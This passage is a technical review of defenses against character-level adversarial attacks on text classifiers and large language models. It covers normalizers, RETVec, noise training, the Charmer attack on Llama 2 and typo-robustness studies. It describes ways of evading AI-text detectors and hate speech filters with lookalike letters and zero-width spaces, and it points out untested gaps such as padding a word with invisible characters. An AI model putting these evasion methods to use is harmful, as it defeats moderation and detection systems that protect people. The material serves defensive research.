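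One study used adaptive attacks to test five ways of cleaning instructions before they reached the model π0.5. The first column of figures shows how much of the model's normal success on ordinary instructions remained with each method.

| Cleaning step | Normal success kept (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| Unicode normalization | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Whitespace normalization | 99.4 | 83.7 |
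| Removing punctuation | 98.6 | 58.3 |
| Spell correction | 96.9 | 31.8 |
| Matching to the nearest known command | 94.2 | 7.4 |

The steps that protected the robot best also reduced its task completion on clean text the most. The model normally completed 95.8% of the tasks in this test. Spell correction lowered that by about 3 percentage points, and command matching lowered it by between 5 and 6.

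The spell corrector had an easier job than one for open text because it used a short list of words for each task, including the verbs and the names of objects. It changed only unlisted words, replacing each with the nearest listed word if there was a single nearest match within one edit for words of up to four letters, or two edits for longer words. If a list hypothetically contained "pen" but not "pan", the corrector would turn a valid request for a pan into a request for a pen. The measured loss of 3.1% doesn't show how often such replacements happened, and some of it could be chance variation between runs.

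Command matching compares the instruction with a fixed list of commands and always outputs the most similar one. The similarity score averages a measure of shared words and one based on edit distance. "Put the pan on the stove" scores about 0.8 against "put the bowl on the stove". If no listed command scores higher, the robot will move the bowl, because the rule has no minimum score for a match.

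The measured loss of 5.8% comes from benchmark tasks, whose valid versions are easy to list, so it is weak evidence of the loss on requests that nobody anticipated. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that the method deliberately gives up open-ended instructions. It would not work for film reviews or emails, which have no finite list of valid versions.

### How much attacked text justifies the loss

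Whether a loss on clean text is worthwhile depends on how much of the text is under attack. If a share *q* of the inputs is attacked, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{accuracy under attack}$$

A defense with a clean loss and a gain under attack beats the undefended model when

$$q>\frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{clean loss}+\text{gain under attack}}$$

The table applies this to the six-task averages of Jones and colleagues, using their beam search with an edit allowed in every word.

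| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacked share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
| Data augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 | 36% |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 78.2 | 35.3 | 22% |
| RobEn, connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 17% |
| RobEn, agglomerative | 76.1 | 73.4 | 13% |

Data augmentation loses the least accuracy on clean text, but it gains so little on attacked text that it needs the largest share of attacked inputs to improve overall accuracy. If 5% of inputs were attacked, undefended BERT would still be the most accurate, at 82.2% overall compared with 76.0% for agglomerative RobEn. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A defender who cares more about attacked texts, for example because they contain threats, would use a defense at a lower share of attacked inputs.

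The tradeoff is better for lighter front ends and sparser attacks. In Pruthi and colleagues' test with one edit per review, the recognizer with pass-through gave a net gain in accuracy once about 2% of reviews were attacked, and with the neutral word at about 6%. The neutral word beat pass-through only when more than 18% of reviews were attacked. Pass-through is therefore the better choice when few attacks are expected, even though the neutral word is more robust.

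These figures depend on the attacker's rules. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed the rules, accuracy on SST-2 fell to zero with and without the front ends. The front ends therefore lowered clean accuracy without protecting against that attacker.

### Building and running a defense

Front ends should take less work to build than noise training because one front end can serve several tasks, but in these experiments only RobEn's codes stayed the same from task to task. Pruthi and colleagues retrained their recognizer for paraphrase detection, and Jones and colleagues trained a new one for each of their six tasks. A general recognizer would avoid this retraining but would probably make more errors, as the background recognizer did when it handled every word.

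Retraining a recognizer is cheap, though. By its published dimensions, the small version has roughly 1.1 million parameters, about 1% of BERT's 110 million.

Strong noise training takes much more computation. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, Charmer took an average of 1.27 seconds and 1.47 edits per SST-2 review against undefended BERT, or about 0.9 seconds per edit. At that rate, making adversarial copies of 10,000 reviews with one edit each would take about 2.4 hours. News items are longer and need about 2.4 seconds per edit, so 10,000 of them would take 6.6 hours. Charmer's faster version would need about half an hour for the reviews, but it finds weaker attacks. The defender has to repeat this computation for every task and every pass over the data.

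A noise-trained model answers as fast as an ordinary one, while a front end adds a step to each query. At the 0.1 seconds per sentence that Keller and colleagues measured, the 2019 recognizer would take 2.4 hours to process about 86,000 sentences, as long as Charmer needs for the 10,000 reviews. The timings may come from different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a busy service could use more computing time on a front end than on adversarial training.

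RobEn does most of its computation up front, when the defender builds the agglomerative clusters once. The time this takes grows at most with *N*²*E*, where *N* is the number of words (100,000 here) and *E* is the number of word pairs that share a misspelling. After that, encoding a known word takes one table lookup, and encoding an unknown string takes at most a few hundred, one for each word it could be a misspelling of. Training a classifier on the codes doesn't require a search for adversarial examples.

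## Designs that combine a front end with noise training

A front end corrects some misspellings and misses or worsens others. The harm from these mistakes depends on whether the classifier was trained on clean text, the front end's output, or raw noisy text.

### What the classifier trains on

Pruthi and colleagues trained their recognizer and classifier separately, so the classifier learned from clean reviews. If a recognizer turns "misreable" into "memorable", such a classifier treats "memorable" as it would in a clean review. A classifier trained on the recognizer's output for misspelled reviews would rely on "memorable" less, because the word would appear in some negative reviews. RobEn's classifier is trained on the codes for the same reason. But the classifier then depends on one front end and needs retraining when that front end changes.

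Training on noisy raw text helps when the front end leaves a misspelling unchanged, because the classifier may have learned to handle strings like "misreable". It doesn't help much when the front end has replaced the misspelling with the wrong word. Noisy training therefore suits front ends that pass on whatever they can't repair, and training on the front end's output suits those that always replace unfamiliar strings.

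### RETVec, a front end that trains on typos

The front end itself can also be trained on noise. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a front end from Google that replaces the subword tokenizer and its table of vectors. It turns each word into 256 numbers, which the classifier takes directly as input.

RETVec first converts each character to its number in Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, and writes that number in binary with 24 digits. It uses up to 16 characters per word, so a word becomes 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. RETVec has no vocabulary, so no string can be out of vocabulary. Swapping two letters to turn "miserable" into "misreable" changes only 8 of the 384 digits. Dropping a letter usually changes more, because every later letter moves one place to the left. "Misrable" differs from "miserable" in 18 digits, assuming that empty places hold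 zeros.

A small network with 230,000 parameters then compresses the 384 digits into the 256 numbers. To train it, Bursztein and colleagues took 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and added 8.88 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with typos. A word could receive up to four typos, covering at most a quarter of its length. The 22 kinds of typo include keyboard slips, swaps, lookalike characters, stray punctuation and emoji.

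The training is pairwise metric learning, which teaches a network to put related items close together. Every batch contains two versions of each word. If *S<sub>ik</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the vectors of strings *i* and *k*, the loss over a batch of *m* strings is

$$L=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\{\frac1\alpha\log\Big[1+\sum_{k\in P_i}e^{-\alpha(S_{ik}-\lambda)}\Big]+\frac1\beta\log\Big[1+\sum_{k\in N_i}e^{\beta(S_{ik}-\lambda)}\Big]\right\}$$

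*P<sub>i</sub>* contains the other version of the same word and *N<sub>i</sub>* contains different words, leaving out pairs the network already handles easily. Bursztein and colleagues set α to 4 and λ to 0.5, so a misspelling whose similarity to its original is 0.3 adds 0.29 to the first term, while one with a similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.05. The second term penalizes different words whose vectors are too similar. The two terms serve the same purposes as RobEn's stability and fidelity, but they produce nearby vectors instead of identical codes.

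The table shows the percent accuracy on AG News of classifiers trained from scratch. The typo columns are averages over three kinds of network. The attack columns are for BERT-Mini, a small version of BERT. SentencePiece and BPE are common subword tokenizers, and fastText builds a vector for an unknown word from its letter sequences.

| Input to the classifier | No typos | Typos in half the words | Typos in every word | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | Pruthi and colleagues' attack |
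|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 92.0 | 86.8 | 49.1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 83.6 |
| SentencePiece | 91.8 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 70.8 |
| BPE | 91.6 | 80.6 | 46.3 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 78.2 |
| fastText | 92.8 | 87.8 | 59.7 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 80.5 |
| RETVec's binary code alone | 91.0 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 82.2 |
| RETVec | 92.6 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 84.6 |

Training on typos adds almost 13 points when every word has a random typo, but almost nothing when an attacker searches for misspellings that fool BERT-Mini. The binary code alone does about as well against those attacks, so most of the advantage over subword tokenizers comes from reading characters. The training helped a convolutional network more, by 4 to 18 points depending on the attack, though that network was also 4.5 points more accurate on clean text. The published figures for a recurrent network are identical for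 TextBugger and DeepWordBug in every row, which is probably a copying error.

Bursztein and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded on average 44.8% of the time against RETVec and 71.3% of the time against SentencePiece. These averages include Pruthi and colleagues' attack, which did little damage to any of the models. TextBugger succeeded against RETVec 67.9% of the time.

RETVec loses little performance on clean text. It averaged 88.0% over four datasets and three kinds of network, compared with 87.1% for whole words and 85.8% for SentencePiece. Its lead came mainly from MASSIVE, a set of short commands in 51 languages. On the two English datasets, fastText was 0.4 points ahead. BERT also has to be pretrained again to use RETVec, and it then averaged 79.1 on the GLUE tasks, compared with 79.6 for the same model with SentencePiece.

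### Google's figures for Gmail

According to Google's security blog post *improving text classification* (2023), using RETVec in Gmail's spam filter raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, by 83%.

The 38% in the blog post probably means 38% of the spam that the old model missed, not 38% more spam overall. Bursztein and colleagues report an internal test in which they replaced only SentencePiece and kept the rest of a spam model the same. With the false positive rate at 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51%, and the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. If the 0.51% means percentage points, the old model had missed only about 1.3% of spam, so the new one couldn't have caught 38% more overall. However, Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam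 following major upgrade* reports a fall of nearly 18% in missed spam, which fits neither reading, so the figures may come from different tests.

All of these are the company's own claims about private data, and they don't separate disguised spam from ordinary spam. They are better evidence that RETVec is practical at scale than that it resists character edits. *RETSim* (2024) applies a similar method to whole texts, for instance to group near-copies of the same spam message. Google Research's *RETVec* code repository has been marked as archived and no longer maintained since April 2025.

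### A normalizer in front of retrained models

A front end need not learn anything if it only undoes changes that have a known reverse. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, built such a program at Meta, the Adversarial Text Normalizer. It reverses three kinds of change:

- **Inserted characters.** It splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are too many and the word doesn't look like a web address, it replaces them with spaces and joins runs of single letters, so "m.i.s.e.r.a.b.l.e" becomes "miserable".
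- **Replaced characters.** Fixed tables map decorative fonts and foreign lookalike letters back to keyboard characters.
- **Censored words.** For each toxic word on a list, it looks for strings of the same length with the same outer letters and punctuation in between, and restores "k!ll" to "kill".

The normalizer processes about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server. Bitton and colleagues limited it to string manipulation because methods that interpret words would take too much computation.

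They put it in front of models that had already been trained on adversarial examples. Here, these were texts that people wrote to fool earlier versions of the model, so they were not mainly misspellings. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the ten models. One detects hate speech, and the other, a DeBERTa model, judges whether one statement follows from another.

| Change to the text | Hate speech, changed text | After normalizing | Inference, changed text | After normalizing |
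|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 80.4 | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 | 39.1 | 64.0 |
| Foreign lookalike letters | 59.3 | 79.1 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Punctuation inside words | 50.7 | 56.4 | 34.6 | 46.4 |
| Spaces inside words | 45.8 | 52.1 | 33.2 | 35.1 |
| Keyboard lookalikes ("@" for "a") | 56.2 | 56.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 |
| Typos | 61.8 | 61.7 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
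| Split words | 60.2 | 60.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Merged words | 77.3 | 77.1 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

The normalizer restored almost all of the lost performance when it could reverse a change exactly. Inserted punctuation and spaces were harder because it often can't identify which ones the attacker added. It doesn't handle typos, split words or merged words, and on those it neither helped nor did much harm. Scores on unaltered text stayed the same, so the normalizer avoids the clean-text losses of recognizers and spell checkers.

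Bitton and colleagues recommend using both defenses, with normalization for character tricks and adversarial retraining for attacks that work through meaning, such as rewording. They favor normalization for character tricks partly because it is faster to update. An engineer can write one function to reverse a new trick, whereas retraining means collecting examples, training the model again and redeploying it. Their results support the advice about normalization, since retrained models were still easy to fool with invisible characters. But these models had not been trained on such tricks, so the results don't show that noise training would fail against them.

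### Normalizing the training set or only the input

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested that case in detectors of AI-generated text. People can disguise machine-written text with character tricks to pass it off as their own. RAID, a large benchmark for such detectors, contains each text in its original form and as altered by each of eleven attacks, including lookalike letters, zero-width spaces (which take up no room on the screen), extra whitespace, misspellings and paraphrases.

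Their normalizer works in five steps:

1. Replace lookalike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а", with Latin ones from a table.
2. Turn curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar symbols into plain ones.
3. Split accented letters into letter and accent, and delete the accent.
4. Delete every invisible formatting character.
5. Collapse repeated whitespace.

None of the steps corrects spelling. The third step cannot replace the first because Unicode treats a Cyrillic letter as a separate character, not a variant of a Latin one.

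These steps undo the lookalike, zero-width and whitespace attacks, restoring the original text character for character. In a training set, the attacked versions therefore become duplicates, which the usual cleaning removes. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, 1,223 distinct texts remained after normalization, a loss of 35.4%, so the model was no longer trained on any examples of the three attacks.

Mady and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on about 1.55 million texts, either raw or normalized, and tested each version on both raw and normalized texts. They repeated this with an extra component that feeds the classifier 30 handmade statistics, such as measures of repetition, for a total of eight configurations. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts detected on RAID's hidden test of 672,000 texts when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. All columns but the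 last are for detectors without the extra component.

| Training texts | Test texts | All texts | Unattacked | Lookalike letters | Zero-width spaces | Misspellings | All texts, with extra component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 94.7 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 87.5 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
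| Normalized | Raw | 79.5 | 95.3 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 95.7 | 75.6 |

The detector fails almost completely on lookalike letters and zero-width spaces when it is trained on normalized text and the test texts are not normalized. Training on raw text recovers most of that loss, and normalizing the test texts recovers all of it. Because the two defenses overlap, normalizing the test texts adds only 1.94 points after training on raw text, compared with 13.45 after training on normalized text, averaged over the versions with and without the extra component.

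Mady and colleagues report that detection rises from 11.05% and 1.12% on the two attacks to 96.98%, but that comparison changes both the training set and the test step. For the same trained model, normalizing the test texts raises detection on lookalike letters from 11.0% to 95.4% or from 85.8% to 97.0%, depending on how the model was trained.

The mechanism is subword tokenization. The tokenizers of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa split words with lookalike letters into 3.4 to 4.1 times as many pieces. Normalization also helped Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with no trained classifier. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI-written text above a random human one, rose from 0.604 to 0.875 on text with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on text with lookalike letters.

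Each result comes from a single training run, but scores spanned 10.68 points when one configuration was trained three times with different random starts. The two-point advantage of training on raw rather than normalized texts, measured on normalized test texts, could therefore be chance. The gains from normalizing the test texts are more reliable because the results with and without normalization come from the same trained model. Normalized training sets also contain about 35% fewer RAID texts, so the training comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. All the texts are in English.

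More noise training had mixed results. Using all of RAID's training data, with roughly six times as many attacked texts, raised the score on RAID by 0.55 points but lowered it by 3.42 points on texts from another benchmark, MAGE.

The misspelling column matters most for attacks such as "misreable", but its results hardly change because misspellings barely affected these detectors to begin with. A typo in a word that would decide a review's sentiment can still leave a text looking machine-written. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about disguised characters but weak evidence about character edits that use ordinary letters.

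### Attackers who know the design

Of these three designs, only Meta's normalizer was tested against people trying to defeat it specifically. Bitton and colleagues asked members of a cybersecurity red team, who attack systems to test them, to disguise hate speech. In the first half of the session they used tricks they knew from the internet, and in the second half they had the normalizer's code. On the resulting 98 texts, the five hate speech models averaged 39.52 without the normalizer and 41.32 with it.

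A gain of 1.8 points on 98 texts amounts to about two texts, which is weak support for Bitton and colleagues' claim of "sufficient robustness gains even in the face of such adaptive adversaries". The attackers often used typos and keyboard lookalikes, which the normalizer ignores. The published scores combine both halves of the session, so the effect of knowing the code is unclear, and the normalizer may have given no protection in the second half.

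Bursztein and colleagues test RETVec against standard attack programs, which query the whole classifier, including RETVec, but don't target weaknesses in its encoding. Two such weaknesses are plausible, and the paper tests neither. If RETVec keeps only the first 16 characters of a word, an attacker could hide the word by putting 16 invisible characters in front of it, unless another step removes them. RETVec also encodes one word at a time, and its training pairs were versions of single words, so it has no way to rejoin "des perate", the kind of split that Charmer used against the recognizer.

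The attacked texts in RAID are fixed, so Mady and colleagues did not test their detectors against an attacker who adapts to them. Such an attacker would have no reason to use lookalike letters and could paraphrase instead. The best configuration detected 89.6% of paraphrased texts.

None of these designs has been tested against Charmer. A natural next test would be to put a normalizer in front of a classifier and train the classifier against Charmer, so that training could focus on edits that use only ordinary letters and spaces.

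## Front ends and typo training for large language models

BERT was trained mostly on books and Wikipedia, where misspellings are rare. Large language models (LLMs) are trained on much larger and messier collections of text, including forum posts and comments, which already contain many typos such as "teh" and "definately". LLMs may therefore gain less from a front end or from noise training.

### What pretraining already teaches

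Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked for tolerance of typos inside OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They gave programming exercises, with and without typos, to versions of the model saved at different stages of pretraining, and compared the vectors that each version computed for the last token. In most of the layers they examined, typos shifted these vectors less on average as training went on. The shift grew in the last layer, but that layer only rescales the output of the one before it, so the growth may not mean much.

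They found the same pattern for correctly spelled text split into unusual subword pieces, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable". The model therefore learned, without special training, that different pieces can spell the same word. BERT's difficulty with this is one reason a single changed letter could do so much damage.

Tolerance of typos is incomplete, especially in small models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced 5% of the characters in Wikipedia passages with neighboring keys and had GPT-2, a model from 2019, continue the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edit distance between its continuations of the clean and misspelled passages was 0.51, compared with 0.18 when 5% of the tokens were replaced at random. The two rates aren't equivalent, since a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one typo when each letter has a 5% chance. A different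 continuation also isn't necessarily worse, so task accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

### Accuracy lost to random typos

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of task accuracy. It covers 18 open models in 12 languages on five tasks: inference, reading comprehension, exam questions, math word problems and translation. Its typo generator, MulTypo, imitates typing on each language's keyboard. MulTypo picks long words more often than short ones, replaces letters with neighboring keys, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers alone because changing them would change the correct answer. On average, English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with unrestricted random edits.

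The table shows the average score of the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests, when the input has one typo per ten words. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Parameters | Score with typos | Loss relative to clean score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
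| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, particularly in the Gemma and OLMo families. This is true when the loss is measured as a percentage of the clean score, but the loss in points hardly depends on model size. The largest Gemma loses about as many points as the smallest, and its percentage loss is lower because its clean score is about 61 instead of 24.

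Inference was the task least sensitive to typos, and math problems were among the most sensitive. At one typo per ten words, Gemma's score didn't drop in English, but it fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. This fits the idea that models learn to tolerate typos from their pretraining data, which contains far more English than Bengali, but it doesn't explain the large loss in Russian.

The kind of typo matters even more at high rates. With seven typos per ten words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma solved 38.8% of math problems when the errors came from MulTypo and only 12.0% when they were unrestricted random edits. One possible reason is that the model's pretraining data included realistic typos. But real human errors, taken from Wikipedia's edit history, lowered accuracy to 16.4%. Some of those errors replace whole words, which makes them harder to undo, so accuracy on human typos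 is probably somewhere between 16.4% and 38.8%.

Korean typos are a useful test because subword tokenizers handle them badly. Korean letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, and a typing error can either produce another valid block or break the block apart. For example, dropping the last letter of 감 leaves 가, another valid syllable. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added such errors to 35,030 four-choice exam questions, changing between 5% and 25% of the syllables. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by up to 10 points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and up to 7 for Qwen3-4B. The 2.4-billion-parameter version of EXAONE lost less accuracy than the larger one when letters within a syllable were swapped. Missing spaces barely affected any of the models, though they had been a serious problem for word recognizers.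 Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, were also more vulnerable to errors inside syllables than to missing spaces.

OpenAI's later models handled typos considerably better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, used GPT-4o to shuffle or change letters in 254 algebra questions from the AQUA dataset. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 57.9%, while GPT-4o lost 0.4 points, o1-mini 2.8 and o3-mini 0.8, or one, seven and two questions. Results were less consistent with lookalike characters, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.9 points but raised o1-mini's by 4.3. A gain of that size on damaged text suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

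These newer models date from 2024 and early 2025. None of the four studies tested the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026. Those models' losses from typos are therefore unknown, though the improvement from one generation to the next gives some reason to expect them to be small.

### Typos chosen to do harm

The accuracy figures above all come from typos that nobody chose for their effect on the model, so accuracy against deliberately chosen typos could be much lower. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 Chat 7B on text classification.

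An LLM can serve as a classifier if it is given the text inside a fixed instruction to output a label. The attacker may edit only the text. Charmer compares the model's next-token probabilities for the possible labels, as it compares a classifier's scores. The attack used the fast version of Charmer and, to save more time, searched only the tokens whose masking changed the loss most.

| Task | Attack success rate | Average number of edits |
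|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.47% | 2.55 |
| QNLI | 93.51% | 2.40 |
| RTE | 97.10% | 1.68 |

On SST-2, Llama 2 was slightly harder to attack than BERT, which the fast version fooled with an average of 1.74 edits. The difference is too small to be very reassuring, and the narrower search may explain it. DeepWordBug, the older attack, succeeded on only 50.82% of the same reviews and needed twice as many edits.

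Searches for damaging edits also work on other models. Mu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single character edit per question lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on grade-school math problems by 5%. Chan and colleagues used gradients to choose replacement tokens for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and in all six models these did more damage than random tokens at the same positions. But none of the 2025 and 2026 studies repeated the Charmer experiment on a newer model. The small losses of GPT-4o and o3-mini are evidence that they cope with accidental typos, but they don't show whether two or three well-chosen edits would still change an answer.

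### The model as its own corrector

An LLM can do the front end's job itself, much as the rewriting models for classifiers did, by first producing a clean version of the user's text. Mu and colleagues built their method, Robustness of Prompting, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o damages a sample of training questions, for instance by shuffling letters.
2. Given pairs of damaged and original questions, an LLM writes an instruction that would turn one into the other.
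3. The system sends each new question to a model with this instruction and receives a corrected question.
4. The answering model receives the corrected question together with a second generated instruction and some solved examples.

They compared correcting the questions first with asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to correct and answer them in one step. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions with shuffled or changed letters. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and SingleEq has problems that need only one equation.

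| Input and method | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question, answered directly | 74.0 | 75.7 | 95.7 |
| Damaged question, answered directly | 57.9 | 69.1 | 89.2 |
| Damaged question, corrected and answered in one step | 53.2 | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Damaged question, corrected first (steps 1 to 3) | 61.0 | 73.8 | 94.7 |

Correcting the question in a separate step recovered most of the loss on the two easier datasets, but only 3 of the 16 points lost on AQUA. Correcting and answering in a single step was no better than not correcting at all, and usually worse. Mu and colleagues explain this as a conflict between restoring the question and reasoning about it. The problem may be specific to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had trouble with multi-step instructions in general.

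They also tried a conventional front end, the dictionary-based Pyspellchecker. It lowered accuracy on SingleEq from 89.2% to 86.4%, while correction by a language model raised it to 94.7%. On two other datasets, the spell checker recovered about 5 points, but the full method did better, with 95.0% on the arithmetic dataset MultiArith. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 90.5% on the clean questions, so part of the full method's advantage must come from the extra instruction and examples in step 4, which were not used with the spell checker.

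A corrector could recover little accuracy on the newer models. On the shuffled AQUA questions, the full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.4 points and o1-mini's by 2.0, and lowered o3-mini's by 0.4. These differences amount to six, five and one of the 254 questions. The method uses between 1,377 and 1,760 tokens per question, compared with 579 to 848 for a direct answer. A service that pays two or three times as much per question needs a larger gain to justify the cost, unless it expects much worse typos.

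### Warning the model, or routing misspelled questions

Lee and Lee tested a separate corrector and two less resource-intensive methods. One adds a sentence to the prompt that warns the model about Korean typos and asks it to work out the intended meaning. The other, which they call Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought, routes only questions that look misspelled to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.

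To recognize misspelled questions, they use the shift that typos cause in the model's hidden states. For each layer *l*, they compute how far apart the average vectors of clean and misspelled questions are, relative to how much the vectors vary within each group:

$$J(l)=\frac{\lVert\mu^{(l)}_{\text{typo}}-\mu^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{(l)}_{\text{typo}}}$$

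Here μ is a group's average vector, and tr Σ is the sum of the variances of its entries. They choose the layer with the clearest separation and train a logistic regression probe there to estimate the probability *P*(typo) from the vector of the question's last token. The model reasons step by step if this probability reaches a threshold and otherwise answers at once. They trained the probe on only 176 questions from a different dataset and misspelled copies of those questions.

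The probe also works on kinds of typo not in its training data. It ranked a random misspelled question above a random clean one 90.5% to 94.3% of the time, depending on the model. At the lowest typo rate, this fell to between 79% and 85%.

The table gives percent accuracy on clean questions, then the average accuracy over the four kinds of error inside syllables. A.X-3.1-Light is a Korean model from SK Telecom.

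| Method | EXAONE 2.4B | EXAONE 7.8B | A.X-3.1-Light | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41.9 / 39.3 | 47.2 / 43.4 | 49.5 / 46.6 | 50.5 / 47.2 |
| Warning about typos | 42.1 / 39.4 | 47.4 / 43.1 | 50.8 / 47.3 | 50.0 / 46.3 |
| Separate corrector | 41.9 / 38.9 | 47.2 / 43.2 | 49.5 / 45.5 | 50.4 / 46.9 |
| Reasoning on every question | 45.2 / 42.1 | 49.7 / 46.6 | 57.1 / 52.8 | 53.7 / 48.5 |
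| Reasoning on routed questions | 42.6 / 41.6 | 47.2 / 46.2 | 49.6 / 50.6 | 50.6 / 48.0 |

The warning made little difference on these questions, but on a set of Korean math problems it reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean text from 34.0% to 18.0%.

The separate corrector, KoGEC, is a translation model that other researchers trained to fix Korean grammar and spelling. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points on clean exam questions but made every model slightly less accurate on misspelled ones. It often missed errors that formed valid syllables, and it sometimes rewrote badly damaged questions into fluent ones with a different meaning, such as turning a question about accounting information into one about information. On the math problems it produced empty or endlessly repeating text even when the question was clean, so Lee and Lee left it out of that test. The harm it does to clean text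 therefore depends on whether the input resembles the text it learned to correct, as it did for the spell checkers that damaged unfamiliar names.

Reasoning raised accuracy the most, but it did so on clean questions as well as misspelled ones. In three of the four models, typos lowered accuracy by more points when the model reasoned on every question than when it answered directly. For Qwen3-4B, the loss grew from 3.3 to 5.2 points. The accuracy gain from reasoning also explains why A.X-3.1-Light with routing scored higher on misspelled questions than on clean ones, most of which it answered without reasoning.

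Routing saves computation by shortening the output by an average of 37% compared with reasoning on every question. To test the probe's choices, Lee and Lee compared it with a router that sent the same number of randomly chosen questions to reasoning. They used only questions that all the models answered correctly without typos. The probe had almost no advantage at the lowest typo rate and an advantage of 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest.

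Routing also avoids a risk of front ends, because a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't change the question's wording. However, routing needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide. Lee and Lee also trained and tested the probe on random typos, but an attacker could look for edits that change the answer without setting off the probe.

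### Training on typos, or reading bytes

Fine-tuning an LLM on misspelled prompts is the counterpart of noise training for BERT, but there is much less evidence for it. Mu and colleagues chose prompting partly because fine-tuning takes so much computation, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained only BERT against Charmer. Ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to help with typos. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning improved scores on clean text, but the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores still fell from about 48% to 33% on math problems with four typos per ten words. Giving the models more solved examples in the prompt didn't reduce the loss from typos either.

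For a classification task, the computation would be manageable. The fast version of Charmer took 1.47 seconds per SST-2 review on Llama 2, so it could attack 10,000 reviews in about four hours. The harder problem is that Charmer needs a correct label to attack, and most prompts to an assistant have none. A consistency term like the one in TRADES would avoid this because it needs no label, but how well it would work for long answers is an open question.

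Another option is to change how the model splits text. Subword regularization shows the model several different splits of the same text during training. Byte-level models read the bytes of the text directly, so they have no subword pieces for a typo to break. Swapping two letters in "miserable" changes two of its nine bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the Korean syllables 감 and 가 take three bytes each and differ only in the last one. The drawback is longer sequences, because an English subword token covers about four letters on average, while a byte-level model processes each letter separately.

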